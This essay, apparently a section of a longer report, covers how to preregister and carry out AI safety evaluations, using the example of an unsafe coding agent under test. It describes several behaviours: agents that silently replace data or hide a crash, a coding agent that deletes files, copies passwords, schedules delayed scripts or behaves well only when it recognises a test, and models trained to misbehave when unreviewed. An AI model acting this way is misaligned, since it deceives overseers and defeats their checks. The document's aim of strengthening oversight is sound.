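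Readers disputed how serious the damage is. One of the AuditBench researchers replied that their main results came from different, larger models. Another reader thought most of the evidence was weak but agreed that planted quirks are too obvious to test audits properly. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, investigates a similar worry, that methods for looking inside a model may work unrealistically well on faults that researchers add after the main training.

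A planted fault can also be too weak. If a faulty copy hardly ever does harm, a plan that passes it will look lenient even though the pass was correct. The outside body should therefore measure how often each copy does harm before the committee uses that copy.

### Checking the analysis alone

Another check takes much less work. It needs no faulty models and tests only the measure and the analysis. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, a study of software that plays a computer game and sorts parts on a simulated conveyor belt. Before running any analysis script on the results, they tested it on positive and negative controls, cases where the script should find something and cases where it should not. They had also checked that their main measure, the share of shots that hit, could distinguish programs they already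 knew to differ.

For the coding agent, an engineer could write 40 logs and put harmful actions in half of them, including copying a password midway through a job. If the scorer misses some of these actions, it needs fixing before anyone registers the plan.

Shin and colleagues also found that 200 supposedly different starting points produced only 103 distinct games, so they counted distinct games instead. Duplicates would also weaken the coding agent's test. If its 300 jobs were 150 jobs that each appeared twice, a clean result would show only that the rate of harm is below about 2%. Finding duplicates takes little expertise. But the committee can't use any of these checks to find out whether the jobs would tempt the coding agent to misbehave.

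### Asking for a system that would pass

A committee wants what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that would very probably have found a flaw if the flaw existed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains her view that a claim earns credibility by passing such a test. A plan with low leniency is a severe test in this sense. If it passes only 5% of systems with a certain fault, it has a 95% chance of catching such a system.

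A plan can test severely for one flaw and still miss others. The draft in the table above tests severely for deleted files but cannot catch a delayed script. To find such gaps, the committee could ask a separate party, such as an outside engineer or another developer's model, to describe an unsafe coding agent that would pass the plan.

Suppose the draft gives each job 40 minutes, and the critic describes an agent that behaves well for the first hour. The committee can see that this agent would pass, even if no member would have thought of the example. It can also ask someone to build the agent, perhaps just by instructing an ordinary model, and run the plan on it. The committee then doesn't have to rely on how persuasive the critic is. Building and testing the agent costs little compared with training 40 copies, and the company could pay the critic for each example that holds up.

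AI critics find some flaws much more easily than others. *SoundnessBench* (2026) took 100 well-designed research proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But models were too lenient towards proposals with subtler, naturally occurring flaws, which are the kind a safety plan is more likely to have.

The committee can test its critic before relying on it. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts a realistic flaw into an experimental design from a published paper, asks models to detect it, and has people judge whether the flaw is genuine. Similarly, the committee could remove one item from a good plan's list of harmful actions and see whether the critic describes an agent that exploits the gap.

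A critic can also succeed too easily, because any finite test would pass an agent that behaves well until next year and then starts deleting files. The committee has to judge which examples are plausible enough to justify changing the plan, and this judgement is fuzzy and may be wrong. It could at least publish the rejected examples with the plan, so that readers know which unsafe systems would pass.

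### Drawing a plan at random

If several authors each write a plan, the committee can draw one at random once the executing agent has finished. In the earlier example with five measures, an author who foresaw every result could pass an unsafe agent 67% of the time. If the committee fixed the five measures and drew one at random, foresight would not help the author, and the chance would return to 20%.

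The protection is weaker when a biased author contributes a whole plan. Suppose the unsafe agent passes the executing agent's plan 67% of the time and each of three plans by other authors 20% of the time. It would pass a plan drawn at random about 32% of the time. The committee could instead require an agent to pass all four plans. If the results were independent, the unsafe agent would do so only about 0.5% of the time, but a safe agent that passed each plan 90% of the time would pass all four only 66% of the time.

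A late draw also keeps the executing agent from adjusting its work to suit the measure. For example, if the agent doesn't know which list of harmful actions will count, it can't use that list to decide which failed runs to exclude. Hidden tests limited Anthropic's automated researchers in a similar way. The committee can wait until the logs are frozen to draw the list, the scorer or the sample of logs to read, but it has to settle the jobs, time limits and logging before the runs begin.

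To prevent tampering with the draw, each author can seal a plan and publish a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Shin and colleagues hashed their preregistrations for the same reason. The random number should come from a source nobody can predict, such as a public lottery held after the executing agent hands over its logs.

The main burdens are writing the extra plans and logging enough to support any of them. The draw does not help if all the authors overlook the same harmful action, because the unsafe agent then passes under every plan. The verdict also depends partly on luck, and a company that dislikes the outcome may want to start again, so the registry needs to record every draw. There seems to be no published trial of this method on AI evaluations.

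### Preregistering for the next model

An author cannot run private pilots on a model that does not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use this to protect research in which a language model labels data. Such research is open to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Their protocol works like this:

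1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers all of this, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Everyone waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first one.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could reject a model after seeing its answers.

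Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in people's food diaries had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. For every combination that gave a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also gave one on the next.

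| Task | What counts as a false finding | False findings | Absent on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | At least 3% labelled as AI-generated | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | At least 53% of second days labelled as lower | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had given false findings on the previous model, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the interval for that proportion runs from about 49% to 97%.

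The 53% threshold is low, since a model guessing at random would reach it about 31% of the time. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached it. A combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, so choosing it in advance gained the researcher almost nothing. On the reviews, 12% of usable results reached the threshold, but a combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 26% of the time, so it kept some of its advantage.

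When a researcher registered the combination that looked most promising, the protocol still blocked them at least 60% of the time. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company's models at a time, the protocol blocked at least half of the false findings, though some of these groups were very small. In the diary task, they also created real effects by resampling the data, and the next model detected these about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The average wait for an eligible model was 14.5 days.

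Waiting without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six later models still gave a false finding with at least one combination. But a researcher could secretly register many analyses and report only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every entry public.

### Why a safety test cannot simply wait

In the studies that Thomas and colleagues have in mind, the model is a measuring instrument. A researcher studying diets can switch to another model to read the diaries, because the research question doesn't depend on which model reads them. In the running example, the coding agent is itself being evaluated, and the company could not learn whether it is safe by testing another model.

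The company could register a plan for the next version of the coding agent before training it. But the plan's author could predict a good deal about it from the current version, and the company could train the next version to pass the registered plan. The makers of Grok, by contrast, had no reason to train it for 11 prompts on food diaries. Keeping the exact jobs sealed would make it harder for the company to train to the test.

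Two parts of the plan can follow the protocol more closely. The scorer is an instrument, so the plan could use the first eligible model released after registration. The author then couldn't have tuned the list of harmful actions to how that model scores, but the engineers would need to check it on sample logs. The plan could also use programming jobs that customers submit after registration. Someone would still have to add the harmful shortcuts, and the author might predict what the jobs will be like.

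### A system that recognises the test

All of these methods can fail if the coding agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Such an agent could pass every plan in a random draw, and a newer version might recognise tests more easily than the last. A critic can always name such an agent as a counterexample. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how often a model mentions that it may be under evaluation, but cautions that its audits do not establish how the model behaves outside scenarios the model may recognise as artificial.

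The outside body can plant this fault too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They then tried ten ways of tricking the models into showing the behaviour. The faulty models showed it no more often than five sound ones, so a plan based on those ten methods could not have told them apart. A committee that found this could add jobs that look unsupervised, but that would check only one of the many clues an agent might use.

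Kane and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the clue. They briefly trained a small, random part of each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, and the models in which the behaviour was already hidden learned it faster. This difference in speed separated the models in all five pairs, and also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. The auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour and be able to train a copy of the model, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The committee could use the method on the coding agent with examples of switching off a monitor, but it would first need faulty and sound copies to learn what speed should count as suspicious.

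## Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

After the safety committee registers its plan, the executing agent still has to carry out the 300 runs, count the harmful actions and reach a verdict. No plan settles every decision, and each one left open gives the agent some control over the result. The committee's plan allows no harmful actions, so a single open decision can change the verdict.

### Gaps in the plan

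Suppose that in one run the coding agent empties a shared cache folder. The plan counts deleting files outside the assignment as harmful, but nobody defined "assignment", so the coding agent passes only if the executing agent decides that clearing a cache is part of the job.

The executing agent also has discretion over some failed runs. The plan excludes a run only if the test machine fails before the coding agent's first command. It doesn't cover a run whose log breaks off halfway, so the executing agent has to choose whether to keep, drop or repeat it. The AI scientist systems described earlier went further and sometimes replaced their data without saying so.

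Reruns can do the most damage. Suppose the executing agent repeats any run that looks odd and keeps the second result, and that every harmful run looks odd to it. A job then counts as harmful only if the coding agent does harm twice. If the coding agent's true rate of harm is 3% and the two runs are independent, that happens in 0.09% of jobs, and the coding agent's chance of passing rises from about 0.01% to 76%. The real increase would be smaller, because a job that provoked harm once will probably do so again. Repeating the whole test raises the chance of passing by less. A coding agent with a true rate of 1% passes 4.9% of the time with one attempt and 14% of the time with three.

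A plan that compares two versions of a system also needs a rule for how many times to repeat the runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. They calculated that detecting a two-point difference in the success rate takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point difference about 36. An agent that can choose when to stop may stop after only two or three runs because they happen to show the difference it was looking for.

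The scorer's settings can also affect the result. A log may be too long for the scoring model to read at once, and if the executing agent shortens it, it may cut the part near the end where the coding agent copied a password. Finally, whoever writes up the result can easily turn "no harmful actions in 300 jobs with planted shortcuts" into "the coding agent is safe". The committee can prevent this by registering the exact sentence that the report will use for a pass and for a fail.

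### The same task with different answers

These gaps matter because agents can fill them differently each time. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the same job of cleaning a Canadian province's records of government appointments and fitting a regression to them. Each model made ten attempts at every combination of two prompt styles and four randomness settings, for 480 attempts in all. Even under identical settings, the estimated slopes differed in size and sometimes in sign. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

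The models mostly agreed on the regression but prepared the data differently, including how they sorted records, how they treated missing values and which records they included. For example, the way a model ordered records with the same date changed which one counted as the first. Few people would think to put a rule about tied dates in a plan.

Sometimes one undefined term causes nearly all the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but no more than 0.25 among agents that used the same measure.

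After written reviews by AI reviewers, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the overall spread stayed almost the same. The spread shrank sharply within some groups of measures when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mainly because they copied those reports. The agents had no clear analytical reason for switching, since many of those measuring trading volume moved from dollars to shares while many others did the opposite. A committee that wants one definition of "assignment" therefore has to write it down.

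A plan can't specify every choice, though. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as unsound, but some of the remaining runs still reached opposite conclusions. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) found that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from these analyses did not fit a fixed list of analytic choices, and that at least one of the unlisted choices changed a conclusion.

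Bertran and colleagues also gave their analysts the documented method of one human team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the method had left few important choices open. The safety committee could run a similar test before it registers a plan, by giving ten independent agents the draft and the same 40 invented logs and comparing their counts of harmful runs. If the counts differ, the draft needs a clearer rule.

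### Good plans and faulty code

Even with a clear plan, an AI still has to write correct code. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, tested this on records of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease of the retina. Researchers in London already had a published analysis of these records to check against. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three tasks in three versions of the software and ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote a statistical plan and carried it out, and in the other nine it carried out a plan that the researchers supplied.

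All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right kind of analysis, but the two best plans led to the worst results. One specified eyesight as a continuous measure, in steps of five letters on an eye chart, but the agent's script entered it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then summarised the results of a corrected rerun without disclosing the crash. The other plan explicitly excluded the number of injections from the model, but the code included it. As a result, the hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster eyes reached good vision for each five letters of better starting sight, was 1.33, compared with 1.43 in the published analysis. The least specific of the nine plans led to code that selected the right eyes and matched the published ratio of 1.43.

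Nine plans are too few to show that a plan's quality makes no difference, and the study used one model and one dataset. The supplied plan did prevent one common mistake. Six of the agent's nine self-planned runs left out 184 eyes by using a strict inequality, such as "below 70" instead of "70 or below". With the supplied plan, seven of the eight runs that finished included the right number of eyes.

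But the agent included the number of injections, even though the supplied plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason why. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low. The researchers think language models follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. If so, this matters especially for safety tests, where some of the most important rules are prohibitions, such as "no second attempts". Having a program refuse the second attempt would be safer than relying on the agent to remember the rule.

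Some faulty results also looked better than the correct ones. In one run, the agent switched programming languages and split the records into 83,088 rows instead of the 35,949 in the published analysis. This raised the model's apparent accuracy at ranking patients from 0.75 to 0.87. Someone who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect an error.

### Scoring how well an agent keeps to its plan

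*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents register a plan and then follow it. The agents try to replicate claims from 39 published social science papers, each of which a human team has already tried to replicate with new data. An agent reads the paper, looks for new data, registers a plan with 30 items, runs the analysis and decides whether the result meets the registered criteria. The benchmark has 3,128 points at which a grader can score the agent's work.

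The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, says the benchmark evaluates, among other things, whether agents keep to the registered plan. But agents get no separate score for this. After running the analysis, the agent itself reports how well the work matched the plan, and it checks this again when it interprets the results. A judge model then grades these documents along with everything else. An agent could therefore depart seriously from the plan and still get a high total score.

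The scores also depend heavily on the judge. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for interpreting the results, the stage that includes the agent's check against its plan.

| Agent's model | Score with GPT-4o as judge | Score with GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 53.4 |

The two judges disagree even about which agent did best. GPT-4o's grades correlated more closely with human grades (0.66) than GPT-5's did (0.53). All these models are now old, and newer judges may do better, but a company would need to check any judge against human graders before relying on it to enforce a plan.

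High scores for running the analysis did not guarantee the right conclusion either. GPT-5 scored 95 for that stage but agreed with the human team's verdict on only 77% of the claims. In one case, an agent's script crashed because it had not loaded any data. The agent repaired it by loading a file called "data_clean", but the original analysis had used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the script ran without an error and gave the wrong answer. The agent presumably saw this as fixing a bug, so it might have left the change out if asked to list its own deviations. The committee should therefore have a program record every change to the code, including repairs.

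### A registry that nobody checks

Medical journals have had the opposite problem. Good records existed, but few people compared them with the final reports. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

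Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. The reports correctly presented 74 of the 97 registered primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of the 818 secondary outcomes (55%). They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct, so openly improving a plan did not count against a trial.

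The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), and two journals rejected every letter they received. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which helps explain why editors and reviewers had not done it.

The study did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies that did. In those studies, switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials. Carelessness may explain many of the rest, but a reader who sees only the report can't tell which changes were careless.

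### A procedure for the executing agent

These findings suggest a way of handling the coding agent's test:

1. Before the first run, the plan's author freezes the plan, the task list, the scorer's prompt and the analysis code, and publishes a hash of them all.
2. A program that the executing agent can't alter records every run, including failed ones, and every change to a file.
3. If the executing agent thinks the plan needs changing, it sends a request with its reason. It can't approve the request itself.
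4. Another party decides on the request while the scores are still sealed.
5. Someone other than the executing agent compares the final report with the frozen plan, item by item, using the code and logs.

Freezing the code removes much of the discretion. A script can exclude only the runs that meet the registered condition, count the rest, compare the count with the threshold and print the registered verdict. But the code needs checking first, because the agent that analysed the eye records turned a good plan into a bad script. Gao and Xiao built a system with such a check to test whether the conclusions of ten published papers depend on how researchers analyse the data. One agent writes the analysis code, another reviews it, and no agent may use the results until the reviewer has no serious objections. Across the ten papers, the reviewers found five errors bad enough to make the results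 untrustworthy, and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

Even when the scores are sealed, the executing agent handles the logs, so when it asks to exclude run 212 because the disk was full, it may know that the coding agent deleted files in that run. The executing agent should therefore propose a rule for all runs, such as "exclude every run in which the disk was full". The approver would see how many runs the rule removes but not which of them were harmful. The final report would give the result with and without the change, as the plan already requires. If an approved change alters the list of harmful actions, the scorer has to apply the new list to all 300 logs, including those it has already read.

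Waiting for approval could delay a test that takes an afternoon. The plan can prevent most delays by specifying how to handle foreseeable problems. For example, it could count a run with a broken log as harmful, as Kasy and Spiess's rule for missing results would.

The final comparison might look like this.

| Item | Frozen plan | What the logs show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | One per task | Two tasks ran twice, and the report used the second run | Unmet |
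| Exclusions | Only failures before the first command | Three runs excluded, all for this reason | Met |
| Scorer | Reads each log in one piece | Eleven long logs read in two parts | Changed with approval |
| Human check | Two engineers read 60 random logs | 60 logs read | Met |
| Result | No harmful actions | None found | Met |

The headline result is a pass, but it may leave out two runs. An AI model could fill in a table like this with far less human work than Goldacre's team needed to check each trial. People should still check the entries that would change the verdict, given how much the two judges in ReplicatorBench disagreed.

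### A draft standard that rejects an unsupported pass

A careful comparison achieves little if the company can still declare a pass. *ERC-8412*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would prevent this in a different setting, where one party pays an AI agent for work. A blockchain is a shared public record that no single party can rewrite and that can run small programs called contracts. The proposal cites COMPare as evidence that registration fails when nobody compares the plan with the report.

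Before any work exists, the buyer registers a hash of the acceptance criteria and a list of items, marking which are required and which may be waived later. When the work arrives, a verifier marks each item as met, waived, unmet or not applicable, and gives an overall verdict. The contract rejects a verdict of "satisfied" if a required item is unmet. This rule would block the pass in the table above until someone dealt with the two repeated runs. A company could apply the same rule in its own release software, without a blockchain.

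*ERC-8412* is still a draft submitted for review, and Ethereum's process allows negative feedback to stop a proposal at that stage. Commenters have found gaps in it. One commenter found that in one version a work order could expire and receive a verdict at the same moment, so "satisfied" could overwrite "expired". The proposer fixed this, but the same commenter then found a combination of marks for which every verdict would fail either the contract's rules or a separate check made outside the blockchain. To catch such gaps, a safety committee should try its verdict rule on every combination of results before it freezes the plan.

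The contract also can't check whether the marks are true. If the verifier marks "one run per task" as met, the contract will accept the pass even if it wasn't. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the party that fills in the table, which is a reason not to give that job to the executing agent.

### When the plan is wrong

An agent that keeps strictly to its plan can also do harm. Suppose the plan calls for logging only until each job ends, and halfway through the test the executing agent notices the coding agent scheduling scripts to run after that. If the executing agent follows the plan and doesn't report the scripts, an unsafe system passes with a perfect compliance record.

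Some of the journal editors who replied to the *COMPare* letters raised a similar worry, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. One wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers may change a plan if they declare the change. They added two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared them.

The eye-disease study suggests that agents won't volunteer such objections. The published analysis had two weaknesses. It ignored the fact that some eyes belonged to the same patient, and several variables broke an assumption of the statistical model. In its 18 analyses, the agent never tested that assumption and mentioned it only once. When the researchers later told it to run diagnostic checks and resolve any problems, it ran the checks in 17 of 18 runs, so it apparently could do them but had to be told to.

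The plan should therefore require the executing agent to report objections. Before the first run, the agent would have to state how the plan could give a misleading result. During the test, it would have to report anything it sees that the plan doesn't count. It would keep following the plan unless the approver changed it, and the committee would have to answer each objection in the final report. In the example, the agent would report the scheduled scripts, and the committee could extend the logging and start again with fresh jobs.

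A general request for objections may work less well than the specific checks in the eye-disease study, because noticing an unexpected script is harder than running a standard test. The committee could measure this with deliberately flawed plans, as it would when testing a critic.

An executing agent biased toward passing the coding agent might also object selectively, to a strict threshold but not to the scripts. The committee can limit the damage by restricting the effect of objections made after the scores are open. An objection that the test was too easy could suspend a pass, but an objection that it was too hard could not turn a fail into a pass. Instead, the company would have to register a new plan and run the test again, with both results on the record.
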